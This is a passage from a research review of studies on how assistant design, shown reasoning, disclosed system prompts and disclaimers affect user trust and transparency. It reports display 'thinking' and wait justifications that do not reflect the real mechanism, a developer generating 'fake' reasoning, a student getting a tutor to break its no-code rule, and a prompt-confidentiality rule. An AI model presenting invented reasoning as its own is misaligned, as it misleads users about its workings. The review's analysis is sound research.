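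A moderate personality can work better than a weak or strong one. In *Vibe Check* (2025), an assistant with a moderately expressed personality scored higher than one with a weakly expressed personality on six measures, which included trust, enjoyment and likeability but not transparency. It also seemed more intelligent and likeable than the assistant with the strongest personality.

### Prompting help that made little difference

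Other studies helped users with their prompts, or gave the model a more elaborate prompt, and found little or no improvement in what users reported. They differ from Zhang's study in several ways, so they don't directly contradict it.

Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, asked 16 people to carry out difficult tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with two assistants, both running on GPT-4. The first was a plain version, and the second looked up passages in the software's documentation and suggested better wording for each message the user sent. By the researchers' own scoring, the second assistant was more accurate, at 64% against 38% for PowerPoint and 66% against 45% for Excel. Users' ratings of accuracy, relevance and ease did not differ significantly between the two. Significantly more people trusted the second assistant on the PowerPoint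 tasks (14, against 4 for the plain one), but there was no significant difference in trust on the Excel tasks.

Only five of the 16 users used the advice on wording, and others called it unnecessary. Unlike a ready-made prompt with a button, the advice arrived after users had asked their question and gave them more to read in the middle of a task. The results for users who ignored it don't show how it would have affected them. The improved assistant also had the documentation, which could account for any difference in ratings.

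The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the assistants did not differ. On the PowerPoint tasks, 12 of the 16 participants found the improved assistant accurate and 8 found the plain one accurate, a sizeable gap, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The same people also rated both assistants, but the researchers used a statistical test meant for separate groups, which probably made real differences harder to detect.

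Khurana and colleagues' interviews are relevant to transparency, although the researchers did not ask about it. Many participants treated the assistant as a search engine and couldn't tell how the wording of a prompt affected the reply. When the plain assistant invented a "Zigzag" menu option, one participant looked for it and wondered why it was missing. Better answers and prompting tips had not given these users a usable understanding of what the assistant was doing.

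In *Is Your Prompt Detailed Enough?*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a prompt coach that encouraged users of an image generator to describe what they wanted in more detail. Over half of the users had thought their prompts sufficient. With the coach, users added detail, but their experience did not improve significantly. The study had 132 participants, more than Zhang's, so sample size is a less convincing explanation for this result, although the study could still have missed a modest effect.

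The instruction and the task both differed. Zhang's ready-made prompt had ChatGPT think of the questions instead of the user, while the coach asked users to do more of the work themselves. Users can also see at once whether a picture matches their request, but the fit between a person and a job is harder to judge without some discussion. Chen and colleagues did find that the coach made people think more carefully. People who thought more carefully also felt better able to judge how far to trust the tool, though this finding is a correlation and relies on self-assessment.

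In *Enhancing Trust in LLM Chatbots for Workplace Support Through User Experience Design*, Gong, Birajdar and colleagues (2024) started from what employees said they wanted. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 42, of whom 14 did not finish. In the survey, 67% chose the more empathetic of the sample replies. When a question was unclear, 44% wanted the chatbot to apologise and decline, and 38% wanted it to ask for clarification and offer its best guess. One interviewee said that an answer would be more trustworthy if the chatbot laid out its reasoning.

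The team then wrote a prompt that told the chatbot to act as friendly support staff with a polite and patient tone, and revised it over eight rounds. They did not test it on users against a version without those instructions. The study can help in deciding what to put in a prompt, but it did not measure the prompt's effect on trust or transparency.

The closest test of a system prompt's level of detail is a master's thesis, *Addressing the User Experience Challenges in LLM Powered Chatbot through Prompt Engineering* (Tran, 2025). Employees of the Dutch bank Rabobank tried the bank's internal assistant with minimal, moderately detailed and very complex system prompts. They preferred the moderate prompt, but their ratings of the experience did not differ significantly between prompts. The moderate prompt may still have a small benefit that the study did not detect. Rankings and ratings differed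 in a similar way in the headline study by Sharma and colleagues.

Tran also compared ways of responding and found that employees liked immediate answers for being simple and clear, but valued clarifying questions and visible step-by-step reasoning when a task was complex or ambiguous. This agrees with the difference between jobs and books in Zhang's study, and suggests that the job site should limit its instruction to requests that leave something important undecided. A receptionist who wants to leave night work but hasn't decided what to do next would find the questions useful. If she asks for dental reception jobs within five miles, the assistant can simply list them.

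## Showing reasoning before the answer

While the user waits, many assistants can now show something like the step-by-step reasoning that Tran's bank employees valued. This text may be the raw reasoning trace, a summary that another model wrote, a list of searches and other steps, or a short statement of aims written only for display. The job site's assistant could show any of the following texts, again invented, before its two suggestions.

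| What the site shows | Text before the answer |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | "She wants days. 14 day jobs on the list. Paying employers go first, so Larkfield, closes at six, fine. Tarn Street doesn't pay but nine to five fits. Larkfield, then Tarn Street." |
| Summary | "I'm looking for daytime jobs that suit front-desk experience and comparing their hours." |
| Steps | "Searched vacancies for 'front desk, days'. Read 14 results. Checked the hours of two." |
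| Statement of aims | "I aim to give the user expert guidance on changing careers, drawing on reliable knowledge of the job market." |

Payment appears only in the raw trace, and even a raw trace can leave out what decided an answer. The summary is accurate and the steps did happen, but the receptionist couldn't learn from either why Larkfield Dental came first. The statement of aims could apply to any two jobs on the list.

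### What the main products show

As of late 2026, Anthropic, like OpenAI, does not give developers the raw reasoning of its main models. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists three settings for Claude: a summary, no text, or (in a trial version) short progress updates that some models write between tool uses. A different model writes the summary. On current models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, developers get no text unless they ask for it. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries.

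Developers using OpenAI's models also have to request a summary of the reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, someone asks for the capital of France. The summary includes the idea of adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, but the answer is only "The capital of France is Paris." Google offers optional summaries for its Gemini models, and *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese page of its developer guide, notes that they can be empty, for instance when the model has done little reasoning.

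These settings apply to developers who build on the models, and the companies' own apps may work differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that users can choose how much the model thinks and that an answer may begin while it is still thinking. Users may therefore start reading the answer before the reasoning is complete.

OpenAI does provide the raw trace of its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. But its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show the trace to users, because it might contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions. The guide recommends showing a summary written by a second model that also blocks harmful content, as in ChatGPT. In the job site example, the raw trace would reveal the rule about employers who pay, and the receptionist would learn more from that rule than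 from anything in the summary.

A line in the system prompt usually can't make an assistant display its reasoning, because a setting controls the display. Asking the model to copy its internal reasoning into the answer may not work either, since Anthropic says that several Claude models might refuse. A prompt writer can still ask for worked steps in the reply, or write a separate prompt that generates text for the display. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that OpenAI's summaries often came back empty, and one had another model write "fake" reasoning to replace them.

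### Thinking written for display

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested how people respond to text of this kind. Their 234 participants, all in the United States, each told a GPT-4o chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had caused difficult feelings. The chatbot replied to each with a short suggestion. For two of the three groups, a panel first showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds.

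The thinking was generated with a separate prompt. Its instructions were to write one or two sentences about the chatbot's "values and intentions", describing what the chatbot aimed to uphold, "not the exact reply". The sentences had to emphasise empathy and a lack of judgment for one group, and reliable knowledge and expert guidance, without any emotional support, for another. The prompt for the advice was the same in all three groups.

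One participant in the expertise group felt guilty about not seeing their parents enough. The panel displayed a promise of "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The advice was to set aside time each week for calls or visits.

| Average rating | Emotional thinking | Expertise thinking | No thinking | Reliable differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 | Emotional above both others |
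| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 | Expertise above none |
| Overall perceived empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 | Emotional above none |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 | Emotional above none |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 | No differences |

The groups also didn't differ reliably in how respectful they found the chatbot or whether they would want to use it again. Three of the four statements in the "understanding and trust" scale are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and the fourth is about whether the user trusted it. None is about whether the user understood the chatbot, and the study had no scale for transparency.

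The gain in understanding and trust is also one of the less secure results. Its p-value across the three groups is .040, which is not significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for all seven outcomes. The results for emotional responsiveness (p = .003) and warmth (p = .009) remain significant. For overall empathy, the paper reports a p-value of .0033, but the published F value of 3.48 implies about .032, which would not be significant after the correction.

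The pause may have had its own effect. The groups that saw thinking waited five seconds for it, and participants often described the wait as a sign that the chatbot was making an effort. The group without thinking had no pause, so comparing it with the others can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the delay. The difference in emotional responsiveness between the two groups that saw thinking is better evidence that the words had an effect, because both waited equally long.

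In their comments, some participants praised the chatbot's transparency. One "appreciated seeing the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer". Another was reassured that "its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". But the text didn't describe how the chatbot formulated its answers, and it mentioned reliable knowledge only because the researchers had asked for that in the prompt. These participants would probably have mistakenly given the chatbot a high rating on a transparency scale.

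The thinking also raised expectations that the advice didn't always meet. One participant in the expertise group expected strategic, personal advice and was disappointed because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Someone in the emotional group had expected a more empathetic answer. Others found the sympathy fake or patronising, or wanted the chatbot to answer faster. A company that adds this kind of text without changing the reply risks disappointing the people who take it seriously.

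### The steps of a data search

An assistant can also list the steps it actually took. In *Effective use of open data portals for social good*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2026) built an assistant on GPT-5 mini that answers questions about public spending in Texas from 89 official datasets. The chat could show which datasets the assistant had found, which tables it had inspected and what it had looked up in the database, and users could open each step to read more in plain language. An earlier version displayed the database queries themselves. Civil servants in a German city who tried that version liked being able to check its work, but said the queries made it look like an "expert tool".

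The researchers gave 223 US citizens living in Texas one of four versions of the new assistant. Two versions showed the steps and two didn't. One version in each pair also had a catalogue beside the chat where users could browse the datasets. Each participant had three tasks, such as comparing the Texas Senate's travel spending in 2023 and 2024.

| Version | Quality of information (1–7) | Government transparency (1–7) | Correct answers |
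|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, no steps | 4.46 | 4.27 | 51% |
| Catalogue and steps | 5.03 | 4.38 | 54% |
| No catalogue, no steps | 5.39 | 4.43 | 62% |
| Steps, no catalogue | 5.47 | 4.76 | 62% |

"Quality of information" measures what the researchers call *representational fidelity*, or how complete, clear, correct and meaningful the information seemed. They treat it as a sign of how well people could interpret the data. The steps improved it (β = .204, p = .035), but this figure describes their effect when the catalogue was also on the screen, because the statistical model has a separate term for the combination of steps and catalogue. The steps raised the rating by 0.57 points with the catalogue and by only 0.08 without it. The two gains did not differ significantly (p = .178), but the evidence that steps help comes mainly from the more crowded screen with the catalogue.

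Participants rated how far they agreed that the assistant had explained in the chat how it reached its answers. The researchers included this question only to check whether people had noticed the steps, but it gives the most useful result for explainability because it is close to a direct measure of perceived explainability. The average rating was 5.27 out of 7 with the steps and 3.47 without them. This 1.8-point gain is much larger than the half-point gain in Zhang's study, even allowing for the longer scale here.

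The evidence on government transparency is weaker. According to the abstract, the design increases it, but the paper reports only an indirect test, in which people who rated the information more highly also rated the government as more transparent. As in Truss's chart study, the same people gave both ratings, so a generous mood could have raised both. The transparency rating also concerns the government of Texas, which people could find open without understanding how the assistant worked.

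The researchers expected the catalogue to help people interpret the data, but it lowered their ratings of the information. They suggest that so much raw data overwhelmed people. Among the 58 people who had both the catalogue and the steps, those who clicked on more tables gave lower ratings (p = .049), though people who were already confused may have been more likely to open the tables. The catalogue may instead have exposed mistakes. The assistant got about one in five answers wrong in the researchers' own tests, and users who looked at the table might have noticed and justifiably given lower ratings.

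Schelhorn and colleagues similarly suggest that the steps may have reassured people without helping them understand the data. The proportions of correct answers barely changed when the assistant showed its steps, which fits this explanation.

### Which layout people prefer

A prompt writer who asks for worked steps in the reply also has to decide how the model should lay them out. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a study in which 50 people recruited in university classes compared six layouts. GPT-5 wrote all the texts, which dealt with arithmetic, factual questions or logic puzzles.

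The simplest layout was a direct answer. The next simplest was step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers prompted with "let's think step by step". In *Plan-and-Solve*, the model writes a plan and then follows it. In *Least-to-Most*, it splits the problem into smaller ones and solves them in order. In *Buffer of Thoughts*, it fills in a general template. *Self-consistency* gives the majority answer from several attempts, with a score for how much they agreed.

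Each person looked for mistakes in six versions of the same solution, one in each layout. The researchers had planted an error in some versions and left the others correct. In the table, a false alarm means someone reported an error in a correct version.

| Layout | Chosen as overall favourite | False alarms | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
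| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Self-consistency | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular layout, but people using it located only 57% of the planted errors and often saw errors that weren't there. Least-to-Most caused the most false alarms, yet people most often named it as best for locating errors and for judging the reasoning critically. They were partly right, because they located over 90% of the planted errors with it. Its subdivisions may simply have made people more suspicious of every step.

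Plain step-by-step text did best on every measure except overall preference. The measure closest to perceived transparency was ease of understanding, but that question was about how easy the reasoning was to follow, not how well people understood the assistant.

The study is small, and each person checked only one text in each layout, so the false-alarm rates probably represent about two people for plain steps and five for Least-to-Most. A larger study could easily change the order. Each layout also came from a different prompt, so the texts differed in length and wording as well as structure.

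Still, a prompt writer has little reason to ask for an elaborate structure just because it looks more thorough. If the receptionist asks how much she would earn after travel costs, the assistant can show the wage, the fares and the subtraction without first announcing a plan.

### When users know something the AI doesn't

Good reasoning can lead people to give too little weight to what they already know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. For each candidate, they first decided on their own, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. Some saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking", some saw brief reasoning, and some saw extensive reasoning. The spinner lasted as long as the brief reasoning, which avoids the problem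 with the pause in Cox's study.

For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had scores for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a score for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. This was the most important of the three scores, and the researchers told everyone that the AI didn't have it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning trace was too long to read in a reasonable time, so the researchers used further prompts to rewrite it. For the extensive version, they asked for "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision", in the first person and "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they asked for the first line of reasoning that was enough to reach the decision, and they required a clear decision with no phrases like "difficult to decide".

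Participants therefore read something between a reasoning trace and a post-hoc explanation. The model that did the rewriting already knew the decision but had to write as though it didn't. In the paper's example, the AI rejects a candidate with little education and moderate experience. The brief version mentions that the company had turned down a better-educated person with the same experience. The extensive version adds that the company had also hired better-educated people with less experience, which makes the rule look less certain.

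| Outcome | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decision agreed with the AI, extra score for participants | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra score (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The paper calls this agreement "trust", but the measure is based on people's decisions, and they didn't rate the AI's transparency. When they had the extra score, both brief and extensive reasoning reliably increased agreement, by about four percentage points. The extensive version had no more effect than the brief one. All groups decided more accurately with the extra score, but those who saw reasoning improved less (p = .042 for the brief version and p = .002 for the extensive one).

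That gain may be smaller partly because people who saw the reasoning had less room to improve. According to Chen and colleagues, seeing it made them slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI helped. But their higher agreement with the AI on the second 20 is harder to justify, because by then they had better information than the AI and knew it.

The receptionist may be in the same position. Suppose a former colleague has told her that Larkfield Dental often keeps its staff until eight. The assistant doesn't have this information, and its reasoning, based on the surgery closing at six, could still persuade her to apply. The job site could instruct the assistant to mention what it couldn't check, such as how late staff really stay. We can't tell from the hiring study whether this would help, because it tested only prompts for reasons in favour of the decision.

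## Telling users how the assistant was instructed and how it works

An assistant can also give users information that isn't about any particular answer. The job site could publish its whole system prompt, or put a one-line summary above the chat: "This assistant recommends vacancies from our list and puts paying employers first." The site could also have the assistant warn that it can't check working hours with employers, or explain how language models work. Either the prompt or the summary would show why Larkfield Dental comes first. The warning would give the receptionist a reason to ask about late evenings. Even an accurate general description of language models wouldn't cover the site's rule on payment.

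### Secret and published prompts

Some companies tell their own models to keep system prompts confidential and recommend that developers who build on those models do the same. Neumann and colleagues quote a Microsoft workshop page, according to which the model should "respectfully decline" to reveal its instructions because they are "confidential and permanent". If a developer pastes in such a line and then adds "Say what you were told to do", the two instructions conflict. It would be clearer to specify what the assistant may reveal, for example "You may tell users how you rank vacancies, but keep the rest of these instructions private."

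The large companies differ in what they publish. OpenAI relies mainly on its *Model Spec*, and promises further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour by other means, such as system messages. The *Model Spec* isn't the text that ChatGPT receives. UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the *Model Spec* as the main document OpenAI has published about system instructions.

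Anthropic leaves the rules for particular features out of the prompts it publishes. For current models, it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, so someone chatting with search on may read a prompt that differs from the one in use. Anthropic also keeps past versions online, though Willison notes that it doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork. By comparing versions, Willison found that Fable 5.1's prompt no longer included several rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude, such as one against inviting them to keep talking. Few users would notice such a change from the replies alone.

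xAI publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok. In July 2025, when Grok had been producing hate speech, the company removed a line that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims and added a similar one three days later. The public record of edits made this visible. But the text of a prompt doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because models don't always follow their system prompts, especially in long conversations.

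### What users say they want to know

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts from company pages and popular online collections. Most came from versions of ChatGPT that people had customised for a single purpose. The researchers sorted the contents into seven topics, including the assistant's role, style, safety rules and the quality of its answers. They then surveyed 109 English-speaking users, showing them real examples. The users were fairly experienced, as 44% used AI at least daily and only 12% had neither known nor suspected that system prompts exist.

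Most respondents (68%) said they definitely wanted system prompts to be transparent, and another 21% said it depended on the situation. Some wanted to see the instructions when the AI gave legal, medical or financial advice, or when it refused a harmless request. The most common reasons for wanting transparency were to trust the system and to learn its capabilities and limits.

More than half of respondents saw no personal reason against disclosing prompts. Those who did mostly said it would be too much information or impractical. Asked separately about general arguments for secrecy, 73% accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, 57% that it could help people misuse the system, and 40% that someone could exploit the prompts politically. Far fewer worried about protecting the company's brand. Many people evidently wanted disclosure despite accepting its risks.

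The complete prompt was the most popular format for disclosure overall (27%), followed by a summary (23%). People preferred the complete prompt in a settings page but a summary at the start of a new chat. They most often wanted disclosure at first use (60%), after an update (55%) and on request in the settings (55%). Neumann and colleagues suggest offering a short guide to the main instructions, with the full text available to anyone who wants it.

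The survey is good evidence that users object to secrecy in principle, but weaker evidence that they would read a published prompt, because agreeing to receive information in a survey takes no effort. The participants had also just considered the risks of system prompts, including hidden bias, which may have made disclosure seem more important. They weren't using an assistant whose prompt they could read, so the survey can't show whether reading it would make them feel better informed.

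### Students who read the tutor's instructions

Bo, Kumar and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested this kind of disclosure in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*. They gave students in an advanced undergraduate databases course a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment in spring 2024. Of the 199 students who completed the assignment, 188 talked to the tutor. Before opening it, students read either its full system prompt, a summary of its goals and restrictions, or an unrelated text about education, and had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds. According to the summary, the tutor would offer hints, clarifications and learning strategies, but would not give direct solutions or discuss other topics.

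The researchers also varied the tutor's replies. For half the students, the system prompt instructed the tutor to end each response with a disclaimer about the limitations of language models, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

The study did not rate transparency or test whether students understood the tutor's purpose, so the only evidence of their understanding comes from their comments. Many students said they had received enough information, and one who had read the full prompt called it "almost too much". They seemed to find the tutor's purpose straightforward, but some misunderstood what it could do. One expected help with approaching the question and was annoyed that the tutor kept repeating definitions.

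Both disclosures raised expectations. Students rated how helpful they expected an instructor-approved tutor to be on a seven-point scale. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.36 points after they read either disclosure, compared with 0.03 after the unrelated text (p < .05). After they used the tutor, ratings fell by 1.28 points among students who had read a disclosure and by 0.83 among those who had not (p = .05). Adding the two changes gives a total fall of about 0.9 points with disclosure and 0.8 without, so the early gain was gone by the end. Students may have taken a statement of the developers' goals for the tutor as a promise of what it would do.

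The results for reliance come from the first question, which students answered alone and could then revise with the tutor's help. The question was hard and the tutor often gave poor advice. After using the tutor, students scored an average of 0.10 marks lower on this one-mark question, yet their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points out of 7. Confidence rose less among students who had read the full system prompt than among those who had read the unrelated text (p < .05). But reading the prompt didn't reliably reduce the marks they lost or the number of changes they made.

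Students shown the full prompt were also more likely to open by putting the question in their own words and less likely to paste it in unchanged, perhaps because they had read that the tutor would not simply solve it. With either disclosure, slightly more students opened with an off-topic message or tried to break the rules. One student who had read the full prompt reported getting the tutor to write code, which it was supposed to refuse.

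The disclaimers may have reduced reliance on the bad advice. Students who saw them lost 0.05 marks on average, compared with 0.14 for the others, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06). They also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 against 1.26, p = .19). They wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words against 22, p = .03), but their ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ reliably from the others'. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as an easy way to reduce over-reliance. Disclaimers are reasonable to try first, but the tutor was wrong so often on this question that the experiment can't show whether they would also make students reject good advice.

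When asked what else they wanted to know, students mentioned the tutor's accuracy, the course material it had learned from and examples of effective prompts. Neither disclosure included accuracy figures. The examples they asked for resemble the visible prompt in the book and job recommender, which users could send as well as read.

### A reason for the speed of a reply

A much shorter disclosure can raise perceived transparency. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested a single sentence shown before each of a chatbot's answers. They first asked ten students to rank five styles of sentence. A detailed sentence in the first person did best overall, while a joke about being a "witty librarian" made one student feel the chatbot was hiding something.

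In the main experiment, 194 people each watched one of four videos, lasting about a minute and a quarter to a minute and a half, in which someone asked a chatbot about astronomy. In two videos the answers appeared almost at once, after about 0.3 seconds. In the other two, the delay depended on the length and complexity of the answer, and a four-sentence explanation of supernovas took 3.9 seconds. One video in each pair included the extra sentence:

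| Speed of replies | What the sentence told users | Trust with the sentence (1–7) | Trust without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The chatbot is looking in its knowledge base for the best match to the question | 6.04 | 5.58 |
| Varied | The chatbot is giving the question to its latest AI model, which will generate an answer | 5.81 | 5.91 |

The sentence increased trust when replies were immediate (p = .018) but not when the delay varied (p = .619). According to the abstract, perceived transparency also improved only with immediate replies, but the results section reports a gain for both speeds together, from 3.30 without the sentence to 3.84 with it. The p-value for that gain, .019, is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about .04. So the evidence supports a modest overall gain in perceived transparency, and the contrast between immediate and varied replies applies only to trust.

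The researchers suggest that people are used to chatbots such as ChatGPT taking time to write an answer, so a short delay needs no explanation, but an immediate reply may seem odd or careless until the chatbot explains it. The ratings fit this idea. Without the sentence, people trusted the immediate chatbot a little less than the slower one, although that difference is uncertain (two-sided p ≈ .09).

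The difference in wording could also explain the result. The immediate chatbot mentioned a knowledge base and the slower one mentioned an AI model, so people may have considered a knowledge base a more reliable source. Neither sentence mentioned time. To separate the effects of speed and wording, the researchers would have had to show each sentence at both speeds. People also rated both chatbots as fairly fast, so the study provides little evidence about waits long enough to be annoying.

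Participants rated transparency by judging whether they could get a lot of information about how the system works and about its reasoning. They gave higher ratings after reading one sentence, even though it didn't describe what had happened. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance with ChatGPT, so the slower chatbot wasn't generating anything. They call these sentences "justifications" because they need not reflect the real mechanism. A prompt writer could easily have an assistant say something similar, and could just as easily mislead users with it.

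### Risks and mechanisms in health advice

An honest account of how language models work may be less flattering. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, reported an experiment with 500 US adults on using AI for health information. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual line "AI can make mistakes" under the chat. The other 384 first read cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad reply and explained what was wrong with it. Some read about the general risks of language models and others about health risks. About half of each group also read cards explaining how the models work, for instance that a model generates text by probability and that it is hard to trace where its statements come from.

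Everyone then viewed the same five conversations on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, with answers from GPT-5.2. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use it. The researchers did not measure perceived transparency. In the table, d is the difference between groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect on trust | Effect on confidence in deciding when to use AI |
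|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the usual disclaimer | Lower (d = −0.45, p < .001) | None reliable (p = .227) |
| Health risks, compared with general risks | Lower (d = −0.26, p = .021) | None reliable (p = .689) |
| Mechanisms added, compared with risks alone | None reliable (d = −0.21, p = .071) | None reliable (p = .773) |

Stating risks clearly reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Explaining the mechanisms had no significant further effect, F(1,380) = 3.28, p = .071, but a small reduction is quite possible. Trust was slightly lower among people who read about the mechanisms, and in a second statistical test the difference was just significant (p = .046).

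The experiment can't show whether explaining mechanisms works less well than listing risks, because nobody read about mechanisms alone. Those who read about them also read the risk cards, which may already have lowered their trust. The first comparison in the table includes people who read both kinds of card, so its effect isn't due to risks alone. Explaining how a language model works without mentioning risks might produce a different result.

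Some participants doubted the account of how chatbots work because it didn't match their experience. One objected that chatbots "will tell me the source sometimes", but another said the account "explains a lot about the kinds of results I have gotten". Assistants now often search the web and give links, so a general statement that their sources can't be traced can seem wrong to someone who has just clicked on one. An assistant's description of itself has to match the product people are using, including its tools.

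After reading the cards, people trusted AI less but felt no better able to decide when to use it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a warning about smoking implies one action, quitting, while a warning about a general-purpose assistant leaves people to decide about each task. Many participants commented that they should check important information, but few said how. In an exploratory analysis, people who did well on a short test of AI knowledge became more confident, while those who did poorly lost more trust and gained no confidence.

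The brief Toronto disclaimers left students' trust ratings much the same but may have made the students slightly harder to mislead. The health cards lowered trust ratings, but the researchers didn't test what people did afterwards. A warning that tells users what to do might do more than either. On the job site, "I can't confirm evening hours, so ask Larkfield Dental how late its staff stay" gives the receptionist a specific question to ask, unlike "AI can make mistakes."

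## Choosing when to explain and how much

Reading an explanation takes time, and the receptionist won't always find it worthwhile. But if the site promised her two jobs and found only one, she may well wonder why. A prompt writer can handle both cases with a conditional instruction, such as "Give reasons when the user asks for them." Researchers have compared several possible conditions, though often with systems other than language models. In two of the experiments below, people gave lower ratings with an explanation than without one.

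### Diagnosing and explaining a diagnosis

Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in healthcare*, asked 98 people in the UK, mostly young women and none of them working in or studying medicine, to imagine being patients who consult ChatGPT. They read twelve short exchanges that the researchers at Bournemouth University had written in advance. In six, ChatGPT diagnosed an illness from the patient's symptoms. In the other six, a doctor had already made the diagnosis and the patient asked ChatGPT about it.

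For each role, two replies gave a reason (a "why" explanation), two gave only a confidence level and two gave no explanation. One of the replies without an explanation was "I'm your personal doctor, you have eczema." The confidence level was always 81%, which the researchers took from ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical examination, so it was not based on the patient's case. Participants rated their trust, their sense of privacy and their intention to use ChatGPT for healthcare, but not transparency.

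| ChatGPT's role and reply | Trust (1–5) | Perceived privacy (1–7) | Intent to use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining, with reasons | 3.14 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Explaining, with confidence | 2.89 | 4.01 | 2.95 |
| Explaining, nothing added | 2.75 | 3.83 | 2.81 |
| Diagnosing, with reasons | 2.66 | 3.79 | 2.73 |
| Diagnosing, with confidence | 2.85 | 3.97 | 2.80 |
| Diagnosing, nothing added | 2.85 | 4.02 | 2.94 |

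Compared with a bare reply, giving reasons increased trust by 0.39 points when ChatGPT explained a doctor's diagnosis and reduced it by 0.19 points when ChatGPT made the diagnosis (p = .002). Effect size was measured by partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect accounts for after setting aside the other effects and people's general tendency to rate high or low. For the interaction between role and explanation, it was .304 for trust, .259 for privacy and .228 for intent to use. These values are large, partly because each person rated every version, but the differences on the rating scales themselves are modest.

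The two patients who received reasons for a doctor's diagnosis had told ChatGPT the most about themselves, including a blood test result in one case, yet the replies they received got the highest privacy ratings. This counts against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a detailed diagnosis may feel intrusive because it implies access to personal information. The privacy ratings also followed nearly the same order as the other two sets of ratings, so all three may mostly reflect how much people liked the reply.

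The researchers also suggest that people prefer ChatGPT to support a doctor rather than replace one. But ChatGPT agreed with the doctor in all six explaining scenarios, and when it only agreed, people trusted it slightly less than when it only gave a diagnosis (p = .045). The phrase "I'm your personal doctor" may have annoyed some people, but every diagnosing reply began with it, so it can't easily explain the differences between those replies.

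The patients' questions fit the results better. Patients who wanted a diagnosis asked questions like "What could this be?", which the name of an illness answers. Of the two patients who received reasons for a doctor's diagnosis, one had asked ChatGPT to explain it further and the other wanted to know what it would mean for him. The replies they received were also about twice as long as the diagnoses given with reasons, and contained more practical advice.

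The illnesses differed as well. The bare diagnoses were chickenpox and eczema, while the ones with reasons were diabetes and pregnancy. In the explaining role, the bare replies confirmed multiple sclerosis and a stroke, where a single sentence could seem callous. A cleaner experiment would use the same illness for all six kinds of reply. The study gives some support to explaining in detail when a user asks for an explanation, which also fits the gains that Truss and colleagues found when a model explained another system's charts. It is much weaker evidence that users respond worse to a diagnosis when it comes with reasons.

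### Answering the user's question

A user who asks why may want only part of the full explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose actions by following explicit goals and rules, so they can list their actual reasons. In one example, a robot fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. When asked why it fetched the card, it gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. When asked why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, it gives only the two reasons that help explain that choice: it had a card, and it prefers to use its own.

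Winikoff then had people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, these shorter *contrastive* explanations or none. Of the 161 respondents, 104 remained after checks for attention and consistency. Typical trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = .009). Results for the drone were similar (3.67 and 3.17, p = .042). Trust among people who received no explanation fell in between and did not differ reliably from that of either group.

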